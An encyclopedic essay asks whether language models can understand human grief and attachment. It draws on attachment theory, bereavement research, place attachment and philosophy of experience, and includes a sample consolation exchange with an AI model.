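# Can an artificial mind understand human grief and attachment?

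## Grief, attachment and four senses of understanding

Grief is a person's response to losing someone or something they had a lasting bond with. Psychologists have studied it mostly in people who have outlived a partner, a parent or a child, though people also grieve for homes and homelands. In recent years, some grieving people have begun talking to language models, AI systems that generate text and whose information about grief comes almost entirely from human writing. Researchers, therapists and the bereaved disagree on whether such a system can understand grief, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

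An invented case helps to distinguish the four senses. A man in his seventies has lost his wife. Her winter coat still hangs in the hall, and he won't let anyone clean it because it smells of her. Six months after her death, his children urge him to sell the house the couple shared for forty years, because the stairs are getting hard for him and the garden is too much. He says he will think about it but does nothing. He might talk it over with an old friend, a therapist or a chatbot.

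Holding on to the coat or the house is not unusual. In *Behavioral interactions and emotional engagement with loss-related objects in bereavement*, Cesur Soysal, Prigerson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 bereaved adults, of whom 83.2% had kept some belonging of the dead person and 20.4% had kept clothing. In *The Primacy of ‘Home’*, a study of older people who had moved into care homes, Kevin says it was important for him "to say cheerio to the house" where he had lived for 34 years.

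### Grief, bereavement, mourning and attachment

Bereavement is the objective situation of having lost someone important to death. Grief is the emotional response to it, and mourning is how a person expresses that response, often through the customs of their culture. *Lived experiences and coping mechanisms of parents following stillbirth* takes these distinctions from Stroebe and Hansson. *Grief and Bereavement in Parents After the Death of a Child* cautions that these distinctions belong to English and to a mainly Western setting, and that other languages may use one word for all three.

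Both works tie grief to the loss of a person. A wider use of the word also has support, because many researchers treat yearning as the core of grief, and people can yearn for a place or a thing. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* lists job loss, romantic breakups and homesickness among the situations in which researchers have found yearning. In this wider sense, the widower would also be grieving for the house if he sold it.

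Attachment is a lasting bond to a particular person or place, shown by seeking closeness and by distress at separation. *My Tears Have Been My Food, Both Day and Night*, drawing on the psychologist Feeney, describes an attachment figure as someone a person seeks to be near, resists separating from, turns to under stress and relies on as a secure base for dealing with the world. When such a figure dies, the attachment system stays active and produces protest, anger, yearning and despair, as *The Relationship Between Adult Attachment and Complicated Grief* describes, and over time most people settle into a symbolic relationship with the dead person. Psychologists developed attachment theory for infants and caregivers and later extended it to adults. Some now speak of place attachment, which would cover the house.

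The coat fits this account well. Cesur Soysal and colleagues suggest that keeping an object may be an outward way of seeking closeness to someone who cannot come back. They also found that people who smelled the object more often had more severe grief, even after allowing for attachment style and difficulty managing emotions. Touching and hugging the object were not separately associated with grief severity. This finding is not a good reason for the widower's children to have the coat cleaned, because the participants' average age was 26, only four had lost a partner, and a survey taken at one moment cannot show whether smelling an object deepens grief or deeper grief leads people to smell it more.

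### What people mean by understanding

Someone has explanatory understanding of the widower if they can say what he feels and why, and can predict what he will do. They would expect him to cancel the estate agent's visit, and would know that if a daughter washed the coat as a kindness, it would hurt him badly. Psychologists have a similar concept, cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks and feels without necessarily feeling it. They measure success at it as empathic accuracy, the match between an observer's judgement and the person's own report. It does not matter how the observer reaches the judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Empathy* gives the example of inferring that a woman feels sad from her diagnosis of depression and general knowledge of the illness, which counts as cognitive empathy. The entry also suggests that the term may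 mislead, since people usually take empathy to mean knowing somehow from the inside.

A person can get all of this right and still advise him badly. Grasp of significance means seeing why this loss matters to this man and giving it proper weight in judgement and advice. The US National Institutes of Health's *Mourning The Death Of A Spouse* (2022) advises people to put off major decisions, such as selling their home. This general advice is sensible, but it can't account for what a particular house means to its owner. In AARP's *I Was Unprepared for the Grief of Selling a Family Home*, the writer recalls hearing that one should wait a year before doing anything drastic. They waited eighteen months to sell their dead mother's house and still found the sale more painful than the first wave of grief. Someone with a grasp of significance would ask the widower what he would be giving up, whether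 he would want to say goodbye to the house as Kevin did, and how that loss compares with the danger of the stairs.

The philosopher Olivia Bailey describes something close to this. In *Empathy and the Value of Humane Understanding*, Bailey (2022) defines humane understanding as the direct apprehension of the intelligibility of another person's emotions, and she holds that it comes only from imagining the other's point of view in an emotionally charged way. If she is right, a system without emotion cannot have humane understanding, however good its advice. Grasp of significance, as defined above, leaves open whether emotion is necessary. It depends on whether the adviser gives the loss the right weight, which an observer can partly check from the advice.

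Experiential knowledge is knowing what it is like to feel something, the way someone who has felt it knows. Many philosophers doubt that any amount of description can supply it, and their standard example is a scientist who knows every fact about colour vision but has never seen red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys others who hold that such knowledge comes in degrees, that it grows with the similarity between one's own experiences and the other person's, and that testimony gives some access to it. On this view, a friend who has lost a husband, one who has lost a father and one who has lost nobody would understand the widower's grief to different degrees, though none of them has had his exact loss.

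Shared feeling, or affective empathy, means being moved oneself by another's emotion. The encyclopedia entry distinguishes it from emotional contagion, which is catching the mood of a room without noticing where it came from; personal distress, which is being upset on one's own account; and sympathy, which is concern for the sufferer. Shared feeling requires more than any of these, because the friend's sadness has to be about the widower's loss and the friend has to be aware of feeling it because of him. Sympathy may need no matching emotion. A therapist seeing a sixth client of the day may share little of what the widower feels and still care a good deal about what becomes of him.

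The demands look different for the three listeners to whom he might turn.

| | Friend | Therapist | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory understanding | Long acquaintance with the couple, and attention | Training in how people grieve, and enough questions to learn how this man does | Reliable inference from what he writes, borne out by what he later says and does |
| Grasp of significance | Setting aside the friend's own opinion of the house | Treating general advice as a starting point | Advice that changes when the meaning of the coat or the house changes, and holds steady when only the wording does |
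| Experiential knowledge | A loss of their own, the closer in kind the better | The same; professional training does not provide it | Felt experience of some sort, and arguably of loss |
| Shared feeling | Sorrow at his loss | Sorrow that leaves attention on the client | A felt state directed at his loss; a sentence of condolence does not establish one |

### How a language model learns about grief

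Developers begin with a very large collection of text, including novels, memoirs, medical articles, forum posts and letters of condolence. They split the text into short pieces (words or parts of words) and give the model a passage with the next piece missing. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the piece the human writer used more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. To give "coat" or "pillowcase" a higher probability than "car" after "It has been six months and I still haven't washed her", the network must have picked up some regularity in what widowed people keep and why. Nobody teaches it a theory of grief. Whatever the network learns about grief, it learns because it helps to predict what people wrote, so grief that people never put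 into words has little effect on the network.

A model at this stage continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Developers next train it on example conversations and then on human feedback. People compare possible replies, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) credits these steps with teaching models to follow instructions and avoid harmful content. They also shape how a model consoles people and what it writes about itself. When an assistant tells the widower that it is sorry, or that as an AI it has no feelings, either statement may come more from this training than from anything inside the system that it describes.

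Many current models also take in images and sound, which another part of the system turns into numbers that the network can process alongside words. The widower could send a picture of the coat or a recording of his shaking voice, but he could only describe the coat's smell.

A language model has never had skin, bodily needs such as food and warmth, a childhood, or a person to lose. Attachment theory treats some of these absences as more important than others. On the account that Cesur Soysal and colleagues summarise, a child first manages its emotions with a caregiver's help and gradually learns to do so alone. The bond grows out of need and dependence, partly through touch. If that is correct, giving a language model a sensor for smell would provide little of what it lacks.

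Animals make a useful comparison with language models, which can describe loss but have no bonds with others. Animals have bodies, needs and companions but no written accounts of loss, so a dog whose owner has died may have a bond it cannot describe. Some philosophers have denied that animals can grieve because they think grief requires a sense of the particular individual, the ability to think about the distant past and future, and an understanding of death. The philosopher Becky Millar argues in *Can Animals Grieve?* that these features do not rule out animal grief and that many animals' responses to loss show them.

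### Why the same question gets opposite answers

People who answer yes usually point to performance. According to *Mentalizing Without a Mind*, AI systems have matched or surpassed people on various theory-of-mind tasks, which test whether someone can work out what others believe, want or feel. Participants in some studies also felt more heard by AI replies than by replies from people without professional training. The test results are relevant to explanatory understanding, while the participants' reports are relevant to perceived empathy, which is a fact about the recipient of a response, namely how well understood they say they feel.

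People who answer no tend to mean understanding that involves experience and feeling. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a work on medical education, argues that effective clinical empathy depends on consciousness and embodied experience, and that computers lack both. Its evidence is that readers rate identical replies as more supportive when they believe a human wrote them. *Mentalizing Without a Mind* reports a similar effect. This finding shows that people want a reply to come from someone, but it doesn't show that effective empathy requires consciousness or embodied experience. The words were identical, so the readers' belief made the difference, and a machine's reply under a human name would presumably be rated just as highly.

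Public comments give concrete examples of that wish and show how easily people mix the senses of understanding. In *A bridge, not a destination*, a study of YouTube comments on AI and therapy, one person recalls that a therapist's open horror at their past began to help them heal, which is a claim about shared feeling. Another, who had used ChatGPT and a human therapist for a year, compares the chatbot to "a plastic person". That sounds like a complaint about missing feeling, but the commenter's reason is that the therapist knew the right questions to ask. A machine could in principle ask the right questions without feeling anything.

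Researchers who divide empathy into parts tend to credit AI with some parts and not others. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* expects AI to do well at recognising emotions, but denies that it shares them or has the concern that moves people to help. *Heartificial Intelligence* reports that, on standard psychological tests, language models did well on cognitive empathy but scored well below human participants on affective empathy. When a test asks respondents to describe their own feelings, however, a model's answers reflect what its developers trained it to write about itself, so neither a low nor a high score is strong evidence of whether it has affective empathy.

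One short exchange can support different verdicts on different senses of understanding. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a sample conversation between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and a user writing as a father three months after the loss of a baby. The model told him that his grief was real, then asked how he and his partner were coping together. He answered that even this question made him feel he was supposed to make it about her, when he had only wanted someone to say that he had lost his son too. The model then said so, and addressed him as the boy's father and not as anyone's support. He thanked it and wrote that he had not realised how badly he needed to hear it. Perceived empathy was high by the end. The model's explanatory understanding was good from the start, since it saw at once that he thought his grief counted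 for less. Its grasp of significance is less certain, because it asked about the couple and acknowledged his own loss in the way he wanted only after he explained what he needed, though many human friends would have asked the same question. The transcript is not evidence either way about experiential knowledge or shared feeling.

### Understanding and consciousness

A system is conscious, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system. The philosopher Brittney Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, calls it an open empirical question whether chatbots can empathise with people or understand their perspective. That seems right for explanatory understanding. A straightforward test is to have the system predict what grieving people feel and do, then compare its predictions with what they actually feel and do. The system need not be conscious to pass,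 just as a doctor can predict the course of a fever without having one. Whether grasping significance requires consciousness is disputed. On Bailey's view, an adviser needs emotion to find another's emotion intelligible, but someone who judges by the quality of the advice need not ask whether the adviser feels anything.

Experiential knowledge and shared feeling both require consciousness, because each consists in feeling something or having felt it. Being conscious would not guarantee either, since a conscious machine that had never been attached to anyone might know no more about the widower's evenings than a small child does. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines, so behavioural experiments alone cannot establish whether a machine understands in these two senses, though they can establish whether it understands in the explanatory sense.

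Some writers treat the question as settled. In *On Grief and Griefbots*, the philosopher Cristina Voinea wants the makers of griefbots, chatbots that imitate a particular dead person, to remind users constantly that these systems lack intention and consciousness. If the reminder is true, the widower can conclude that the system does not share his sorrow, but he cannot tell from this whether its advice about the house is any good.

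## What people lose with a person or a place, and the body's part in it

Theories of grief differ on what a bereaved person has lost. Attachment theorists say it is someone who made the world feel safe. Other psychologists ask what becomes of the relationship after a death, and how the survivor takes over the tasks the dead person used to do. Some philosophers say a griever loses possibilities, or part of their identity. An observer needs some grasp of all this to explain what grieving people do or to advise them well. A careful reader can learn much of it from books, though the bodily side of attachment is harder to learn that way.

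Writers on grief also use "understanding" for something that happens in the griever, as when a widow comes to understand, over months, that her husband is dead. This differs from a friend's understanding of the widow, and either can exist without the other.

### Attachment and separation

In the early 1950s most psychoanalysts and learning theorists thought that a baby becomes attached to its mother because she feeds it. The British psychiatrist John Bowlby came to doubt this, partly because of research on animals. Konrad Lorenz had found that the young of some bird species bond strongly with a mother figure just by being exposed to her, even if she doesn't feed them. Harry Harlow found that infant rhesus monkeys would cling to a dummy that gave no milk, as long as it was soft.

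Bowlby (1975), in *Attachment Theory, Separation Anxiety, and Mourning*, lists fright, tiredness, hunger and strange surroundings among the things that make a child seek closeness, which he calls attachment behaviour. The sight or sound of the mother will often end it, but a very upset child may need to touch her, cling to her or be cuddled. The bond is with her in particular, and it can form even if she repeatedly punishes the child. Bowlby compares separation anxiety to the anxiety of a general whose expeditionary force has lost contact with its base.

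*Attachment theory* grew out of observing small children who were temporarily separated from their mothers. *Observations of Young Children* describes how a child of 15 to 30 months usually responds to a first separation. The child protests for anything from a few hours to more than a week, acutely distressed and trying hard to get its mother back. Despair follows, and then detachment, though a child may spend days or weeks moving between one phase and the next. Bowlby thought that anger during such separations helps the child overcome obstacles to reunion and discourages the mother from leaving again.

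*Attachment, Loss, and the Experience of Grief* summarises Bowlby's explanation that people's responses to loss evolved around losses that could be reversed. In his account, much of what grieving people do, including getting angry, is an attempt to recover someone who can't come back. They may blame themselves, the dead person or a third party, as though finding the culprit could undo the death, and they often know that the blame is unfair.

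Bowlby and his colleague Colin Murray Parkes described four phases of grief in adults. Numbness usually lasts from a few hours to a week. Yearning and searching may go on for months and sometimes years. Disorganisation and despair come next, followed by a greater or lesser degree of reorganisation. In the second phase, a widow may weep because she knows her husband is dead and, moments later, think footsteps at five o'clock are him coming home from work. Bowlby cites a study by Rees of 227 widows and 66 widowers, in which 39% had experiences of this kind and 14% had hallucinations or illusions of the dead spouse's presence.

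Bowlby attributes the footsteps to the widow's attachment behaviour, which was directed at her husband for years, even when he was away, and is still directed at him now that he is dead. She lives in what Bowlby calls "two incompatible worlds", one where she can still get him back and one where he has gone for good. Her attitude to his belongings may also swing between treasuring them and avoiding anything that might bring on another pang.

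*Growing around grief*, a later study of young people in the UK who had lost a parent, criticises stage models, including Bowlby and Parkes's phases, as rigid and having little empirical support. The criticism is fair if someone uses the phases as a timetable. Bowlby himself wrote that bereaved people often move back and forth between phases in the short term and tend to progress through them only over the long term. A person or machine that had learned the phases as a fixed sequence would be bad at predicting how grieving people behave. One that had learned about the two worlds would expect a widow to give away her husband's shoes but keep his place at the table.

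### Keeping the bond and rebuilding a life

For much of the twentieth century, many Western psychologists thought the purpose of grief was to let go. Dennis Klass began to doubt this while studying a self-help group for parents whose children had died. The parents went on including their dead children in family life, yet they seemed mentally healthy to him. He reasoned that either the whole group was ill or the definition of illness was wrong. Phyllis Silverman had noticed that bereaved children kept up an inner relationship with a dead parent, and Steven Nickman had seen something similar between adopted people and their birth families. In 1996 the three published *Continuing Bonds*, which argued that an enduring relationship with the dead is a common part of grieving.

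Whether such a bond helps is less clear. In *Still With Me?* (2022), Hopf, Eckstein and colleagues gave questionnaires to 364 bereaved people in Germany. They separated externalised bonds, such as illusions and hallucinations of the dead person, from internalised ones, in which the survivor draws on the dead person as a source of security. Both kinds were associated with more symptoms of complicated grief and with more personal growth. An observer who knew that a widow talks to her husband's photograph could therefore infer little about how she is coping.

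*Continuing Bonds after Loss by Suicide* (Goodall, Krysinska and Andriessen, 2022) reviewed 15 studies and found that people mostly described their continuing bonds as positive. Thirteen of the studies were qualitative, and the reviewers rated the two quantitative ones as poor. Culture may matter too. Lalande and Bonanno found in 2006 that stronger bonds went with worse adjustment among bereaved Americans and better adjustment among bereaved Chinese participants. Bowlby had already remarked that Western cultures tend to frown on dwelling on the past, while people in Japan encouraged a widow to keep a constant sense of her husband's presence. A language model that learned mostly from English-language advice could easily treat one culture's view of healthy grief as universal.

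Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut's dual process model describes how bereaved people divide their effort between two sources of strain, the loss itself and having to live differently because of it. *Influence of loss- and restoration-oriented stressors on grief in times of COVID-19* gives visiting the grave as an example of the first and taking over the dead person's everyday tasks as an example of the second. Stroebe and Schut think people who cope well move between the two and also take time off from both. A widower who spends an afternoon learning to use the washing machine is coping with his wife's death as much as one who spends it looking at photographs.

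People bereaved by suicide often feel both sides at once instead of moving between them, according to *A suicide bereavement model*. They may accept that they couldn't have known what was coming and still feel guilty that they didn't. Grief also changes from day to day. *Mobile-Based Ecological Momentary Interventions for Grief in China and Switzerland* reports that sadness about the loss fluctuates more than numbness does, and that yearning is often "bittersweet", mixing pain with good memories. Most research misses such changes because researchers have usually questioned people only once. *Daily life after the death of a loved one* (Ergun, Topal and colleagues, 2026) tries to address this weakness by reviewing studies that question bereaved people every day or several times a day. Nobody has established the best balance between facing the loss and rebuilding.

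For an adviser, timing matters as much as content. Advice about the garden may be welcome one day and hurtful the next, and the adviser has to find out which day it is. Bowlby cites a study by Maddison and Walker that suggests what goes wrong when people don't. Widows who were doing fairly well after a year recalled people who had made it easy for them to cry and to talk about their husbands, while those doing badly recalled people who had told them to pull themselves together. These accounts were retrospective, so the widows in a worse state may have remembered their friends less kindly. Even so, their complaint is that friends who presumably knew widows are sad didn't grasp how much the sadness mattered.

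All of these models start from a death, but grief can begin before one. Pauline Boss used the term ambiguous loss for when someone is physically present but psychologically absent, as in advanced dementia, or physically absent but still present in the family's mind, as when a person disappears. Manevich and Haber (2026), in *Non-death loss and GenAI*, compare the grief of dementia with grief after death. A death is a single, certain event, with funeral customs and a recognised new status such as widow or orphan. The wife of a man with dementia loses him gradually and without a ceremony, often while nursing him, and sometimes others barely recognise that she is grieving. She also finds it hard to settle on a memory of the man he was, because he is still alive but changed. Manevich and Haber cite a meta-analysis in which grief before a death was the strongest predictor of prolonged grief afterwards.

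### Judgement, possibility and identity

Martha Nussbaum treats emotions as judgements of value. On this view, to grieve is to judge that someone very important to one's own life has gone. If grief were only this judgement, its content would be easy to pass on, because a friend, a stranger or a language model could learn from one sentence that a woman's husband mattered enormously to her and that he is dead.

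Many grieving people find that the sentence "he is dead" has little effect on them. Matthew Ratcliffe points out that it can feel hollow even to someone who sincerely believes it, because the habits of a shared life have not yet changed. On Ratcliffe's account, as Millar sets it out, a person's projects, values and pastimes come to depend on someone else over many years, and many possibilities are lost when that person dies. The mourner no longer sees a holiday brochure on the table as an invitation to travel. Nussbaum allows for something like this when she describes a mourner whose expectations fail repeatedly and who has to revise her thinking in response. Ratcliffe and Nussbaum differ partly in emphasis, but the difference matters for an observer, who can learn of a mourner's judgement from one sentence but needs long acquaintance with her daily life to understand how her possibilities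 have changed.

Michael Cholbi's account of grief centres on identity. People build their sense of who they are, and of what they have reason to do, partly around those they share their lives with. A man who has thought of himself as a husband for forty years has to work out, after his wife dies, which of his reasons for acting still hold. Cholbi calls this a crisis in practical identity. People put this part of grief into words more than any other, because working through it involves describing their own lives, and it suits a conversation with a friend, a therapist or possibly a machine.

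Not every griever can do that kind of work. The psychologist Svend Brinkmann has argued that grief requires a grasp of mortality, including the inevitability of death, and that a dog pining for its owner has only separation anxiety. Millar replies that this would exclude young children, who may not have a mature concept of death until about the age of ten. Millar cites a case in which children at their mother's funeral kept running up to the coffin to kiss her, looking back each time as they ran away, in the hope that she would wake up like Snow White. Millar thinks it arbitrary to exclude those kisses from the children's grief because they had not yet accepted that death is permanent.

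Millar concludes that the understanding central to grief is practical. A bereaved person keeps encountering the absence, in an empty chair or a phone call that doesn't come, and slowly changes how they live. They usually accept the fact of the death early, and often only shallowly. Many animals also have habits built around a companion, and they can go through the same slow adjustment without grasping that the companion has died. Millar quotes the anthropologist Barbara King's account of Willa, a cat whose sister had died that month. Willa looked on the cushion by the fire, then behind the pillows on the bed, and wailed at each place.

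A change in behaviour after a death is not enough by itself to show grief. Ants carry their dead out of the nest, but they also carry out anything sprayed with oleic acid, which dead ants give off. An ant acting on one chemical cue cannot come to see that it was mistaken. Millar therefore requires responses flexible enough to go wrong, such as looking for a companion in a place where it no longer is. The response must also concern a particular individual. In one study, female baboons who had lost a close relative to a predator had raised stress hormones, while unrelated females who had seen the same attack did not.

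Against this last point, Brinkmann objects that a dog would not notice if its owner's identical twin, with the same smell, took the owner's place. Millar answers that a person would also be fooled by a perfect copy of a partner, and nobody concludes from this that people do not love individuals. That seems right. The evidence that animals adjust slowly is weaker, because much of it comes from people who live with them. In a survey of dog owners, nearly 90% said that a dog changed for the worse after another dog in the household died, and about a quarter of those said that the changes lasted more than six months. Grieving owners may have seen their own feelings in the dog.

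Millar admits that this account deflates grief somewhat, because it leaves out the revision of identity that Cholbi describes and much of the long view into past and future that Ratcliffe describes. It also separates grieving from explaining grief more sharply than the other accounts do. On this account, a language model has no loss of its own to come to terms with, because it has no shared life with anyone for a death to disrupt. Whether it can understand someone else's loss depends instead on how much of their disrupted habits grieving people manage to describe.

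### Places

Some researchers use place attachment to explain both homesickness and grief over damage to the natural world, as *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* notes. Attachment theory doesn't obviously extend from people to places, since a house cannot respond to a frightened child. But a familiar place can be somewhere safe to return to, and it is where people spent much of their time with those they loved.

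The classic study of grief for a place followed people displaced from Boston's West End, a working-class neighbourhood that the city mostly demolished in a slum clearance in the late 1950s. Marc Fried's research team interviewed residents before they moved and again about two years afterwards. Nearly half of the women and more than a third of the men described long-lasting sadness or depression after the move. The residents most committed to the neighbourhood beforehand were the most likely to grieve. Fried thought they had lost a sense of themselves that depended on familiar streets and a settled circle of neighbours. Because the residents lost both at once, the study cannot show how much of their grief was for the streets.

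Fried interviewed people before as well as after their loss, a rare advantage in grief research. The same design could test explanatory understanding. A language model could read what residents said about their neighbourhood before a move and predict who would grieve for it and what they would miss. Researchers could then check the predictions against what the same people said two years later.

The environmental psychologists Leila Scannell and Robert Gifford organised research on place attachment under three headings: the person, the psychological process and the place. An attachment may belong to an individual or to a group, such as a village that shares a shrine. The process includes feelings about the place, memories and beliefs about it, and behaviour such as staying close or going back. People may be attached to the building or landscape itself, or to the social life there. Two sisters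 selling their parents' house may both say they will miss it, one because of the garden and the other because the family met there at Christmas. An adviser who heard only "I'll miss the house" would not know which reason applied, and the advice would differ, since the second sister might be content to hold Christmas at her own home.

A person can lose a place without leaving it. The Australian philosopher Glenn Albrecht coined the word *solastalgia* for the distress people feel when their home environment changes around them. He developed the idea from people in the Upper Hunter Valley of New South Wales, who felt homesick while still living there because open-cut coal mining had transformed the landscape. Their position resembles that of the wife whose husband has dementia, because the place they had loved was still there but was no longer the same.

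People driven out by war or persecution may still have a house standing, with someone else living in it, and may be able to return one day. Their loss has the uncertainty that Boss describes in families of the missing. This complicates the advice to rebuild, which assumes that the old life is over. A refugee who won't buy furniture may be failing to adjust, or may be refusing to treat the move as permanent. To understand the refusal, an adviser would need to know what the person hopes for, and might need to know something about the war.

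### How much of it is bodily?

Bowlby's theory includes the body from the beginning, since sometimes only touch will calm a child. Millar describes later work by Myron Hofer, who found marked similarities between infants' responses to separation and adults' responses to bereavement. This research suggests that a caregiver's feeding and touch also help regulate a baby's temperature, sleep, arousal and heart rate. When researchers separated young rats and monkeys from their mothers, the animals searched and called, and their heart rates and temperatures fell. Hofer suggested that adults also regulate one another, so that a death removes something the survivor's body had come to rely on.

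Hofer's idea is an attractive explanation for the sleeplessness and restlessness of new widows and widowers, who may have slept beside the same person for decades. But a young rat needs its mother to stay warm, whereas a healthy adult can keep a normal temperature alone. The similarity between infants and bereaved adults supports Hofer's idea but doesn't show that the same bodily mechanism is at work in both.

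Fast nerve fibres in the skin carry information about what a person is touching and where. Slower ones, called C-tactile fibres, respond best to gentle stroking at a few centimetres a second, at about the temperature of another person's skin. People also tend to find strokes at that speed the most pleasant. These fibres are plentiful in hairy skin, such as that of the forearm, and their signals reach the insula, a part of the brain involved in sensing the body's internal state. Gentle contact between partners is close to this kind of stroking. When a partner dies, a survivor who lives alone may go from having such contact daily to having almost none, and the company of friends does not necessarily replace it.

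The physiology explains why a hand on the arm feels as it does, but not why one person's hand matters more than another's. A masseur who strokes a widow's arm at the same speed as her husband did can activate the same nerve fibres, and she may enjoy the massage and miss him just as much afterwards. His touch was different because of her history with him, which the nerve fibres in her arm don't record.

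Smell may be more closely tied to particular people, since even newborns respond differently to the smell of their own mother's milk and another woman's. In the survey by Cesur Soysal and colleagues, participants touched a dead person's belongings more often than they smelled them, with average scores of 3.5 for touching and 2.2 for smelling on a five-point scale. Both were associated with more severe grief, but only the association with smelling remained after the researchers accounted for other differences between people.

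They ran that analysis on the 143 participants with complete answers. Time since the death, attachment style, difficulty managing emotions and similar factors together accounted for about 35% of the variation in grief severity. Adding how people behaved and felt around the objects raised this to about 56%. The strongest added factor was the pain people felt during contact. This isn't surprising, because pain is close to what a grief questionnaire measures. Cesur Soysal and colleagues tentatively suggest that smell may act on emotion through its close connections with brain areas that handle feeling.

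Handling the belongings of someone who has died can hurt and still be welcome. Goldstein and colleagues, cited by Cesur Soysal and colleagues, studied mothers who had lost an infant and found that 98% had kept objects. Mothers with prolonged grief disorder felt more distress when they handled the objects, but they mostly described this distress as restorative, so it would have been a mistake to take it as a sign that the objects should go.

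Researchers define yearning partly in terms of thought, although people often describe it as an ache and it can seem the most bodily part of grief. *Co-occurrence of approach and avoidance in prolonged grief* describes it as repetitive thinking and feeling about a lost person, marked by intense, unsatisfied desire. Comtesse and Smith (2026), in *Desire thinking as a cognitive mechanism of yearning after bereavement*, start from its resemblance to craving. They developed a questionnaire to measure how much bereaved people deliberately dwell on what they want back. They then followed 275 bereaved people from the first six months after the loss to test whether such thinking comes before yearning and attempts to feel close to the dead. If deliberate thinking contributes to yearning, then people can write down part of what yearning involves.

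Brain studies suggest a similar mixture. Mary-Frances O'Connor and colleagues scanned the brains of about two dozen women who had lost a mother or sister to breast cancer, while showing them photographs of the dead woman and words connected with her death. Regions associated with pain responded in the women generally, but only those with unusually severe and lasting grief also showed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. This activity was greater in women who reported more yearning. Manevich and Haber mention the view, based on findings like this, that prolonged grief has something in common with addiction. The sample was small, and the nucleus accumbens is active in many kinds of wanting, so activity there cannot by itself identify yearning for a person.

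In O'Connor's study, photographs and words were enough to bring on the response in people who had known the dead woman all or most of their lives. They did not touch or smell anything of hers in the scanner. Yearning therefore does not require current sensation. It may require a past full of sensation, but the experiment cannot settle that because everyone in it had such a past.

Habit depends on the body in another way. Someone who has lived in a house for decades finds the light switch in the dark and steps over the loose stair without thinking. People rarely mention this knowledge because they rarely notice it until they move to a new flat and reach for a switch on the wrong wall. A death exposes habits in the same way, as when a widower puts out two cups. Ratcliffe and Millar's claim that grief involves relearning how to act seems most literally true of these small movements, for which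 the griever has to retrain his body as well as his mind.

### What people can and cannot put into words

A questionnaire records only what people can answer, so it is a poor guide to what they cannot express. A better clue is whether researchers learned about each part of grief by asking people, watching them or measuring their bodies. The table sorts the parts on that basis, and the sorting is an inference.

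| Part of the loss | How researchers learn of it | How far words go |
|---|---|---|
| That the person mattered and is gone | People say so | All the way, though the sentence may feel hollow to the griever |
| A changed identity | Interviews and memoirs | A long way, sometimes only years later |
| Yearning | Questionnaires | People can name and rate it, but one person's "intense" may not match another's |
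| Sensed presence | Asking the widowed | People can describe it, though it may baffle them |
| Habits and expectations | Moments when they fail | One at a time; most go unmentioned |
| Searching for the dead | Watching what people do | Some searchers do not know they are searching |
| The person's smell and touch | Asking about contact with belongings | People can report the contact and how it felt, but convey the smell itself mainly by comparison |
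| Changes in heart rate or stress hormones | Instruments | Hardly at all |

A griever's inability to describe part of their grief is often a smaller obstacle to explanatory understanding than it seems, because other people may record what the griever cannot say. Bowlby thought that some bereaved people are wholly unaware that part of them is still searching for the person they lost. A daughter may notice that her father slows down whenever he passes a certain bus stop, and mention it in a letter. Physiologists publish stress hormone measurements from baboons, which cannot describe what happens in their bodies. A language model can learn about unconscious searching and bodily regulation from accounts like these, and use them to explain and predict what a particular griever does.

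The significance of a loss is hard for a machine to grasp because it depends on one person's habits and history. Knowing that widowed people miss small routines doesn't reveal which routine will hurt this widow most. She may not know herself until the first Sunday that nobody brings her tea. A friend who had often stayed in the house might guess, but a machine would have to ask, as would a therapist.

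A particular person's smell is hard to convey in writing. A widow might say that her husband's jacket smells of pipe tobacco and engine oil, and a reader who knows both smells can imagine them together but still won't know how he smelled. A friend who never met him won't know either, but can draw on the smell of someone they loved to understand what she remembers. A language model has never smelled anyone, so it has no such experience to reason from.

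## Philosophical arguments about understanding without experience

Philosophers debated how much a person can learn about an experience without having it long before chatbots existed. Their arguments also apply to a language model, which learns about grief from text without having grieved. Some philosophers say such a system lacks the experience itself, others say it lacks an emotional response to the griever, and others say it has nothing of its own to lose. The difference matters because a system could fall short in any of these ways and still correctly predict what a widower will do with his wife's coat.

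### What description leaves out

In 1974 Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. A person can imagine having webbed arms and poor eyesight, catching insects in the mouth at dusk and hanging upside down in an attic all day. Nagel objected that imagining this told him only what it would be like for him to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. He didn't think adding to his own experience or subtracting from it would help. "Our own experience provides the basic material for our imagination," he wrote, and human experience is the wrong material for imagining a bat's.

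The scientist who has never seen red comes from a 1982 paper by Frank Jackson, *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Her name is Mary. She has normal eyesight but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she learns the complete science of colour from textbooks and black-and-white lectures. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson's argument runs like this:

1. In the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour and colour vision.
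2. When she sees the tomato, she learns something new, namely what seeing red is like.
3. Therefore, the physical facts leave out something about seeing red.

Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Kind (2018) points out in *What Imagination Teaches* that most philosophers who reject this conclusion still accept his premise that Mary learns something new when she first sees red. Paul Churchland and Daniel Dennett are exceptions, and argue that Mary could know what seeing red is like while still in the room. A language model starts with less knowledge than Mary does, because nobody has a complete science of grief to give it.

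In L. A. Paul's version of the argument, Mary is an ordinary person who hasn't seen colour, rather than a scientist. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches people something they could not have learned without it, and personally transformative if it changes their point of view so much that even their core preferences may change. Becoming a parent is one of Paul's main examples. Kind adds the death of a parent or a child, which people often describe as life-changing. Paul holds that stories, testimony and theories can't teach anyone what a new type of experience is like.

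If Paul is right, the widower could not have known while his wife was alive what life without her would be like, and her death may have changed what he wants. An adviser who relies on what the widower wanted last year could easily misjudge what he wants now. Other people's accounts can partly make up for this. Many widowed people have described how their wishes changed, and an adviser who has read those accounts could warn him that his feelings about the house may change too. The warning could be accurate even if the adviser, human or machine, had no idea what the change feels like.

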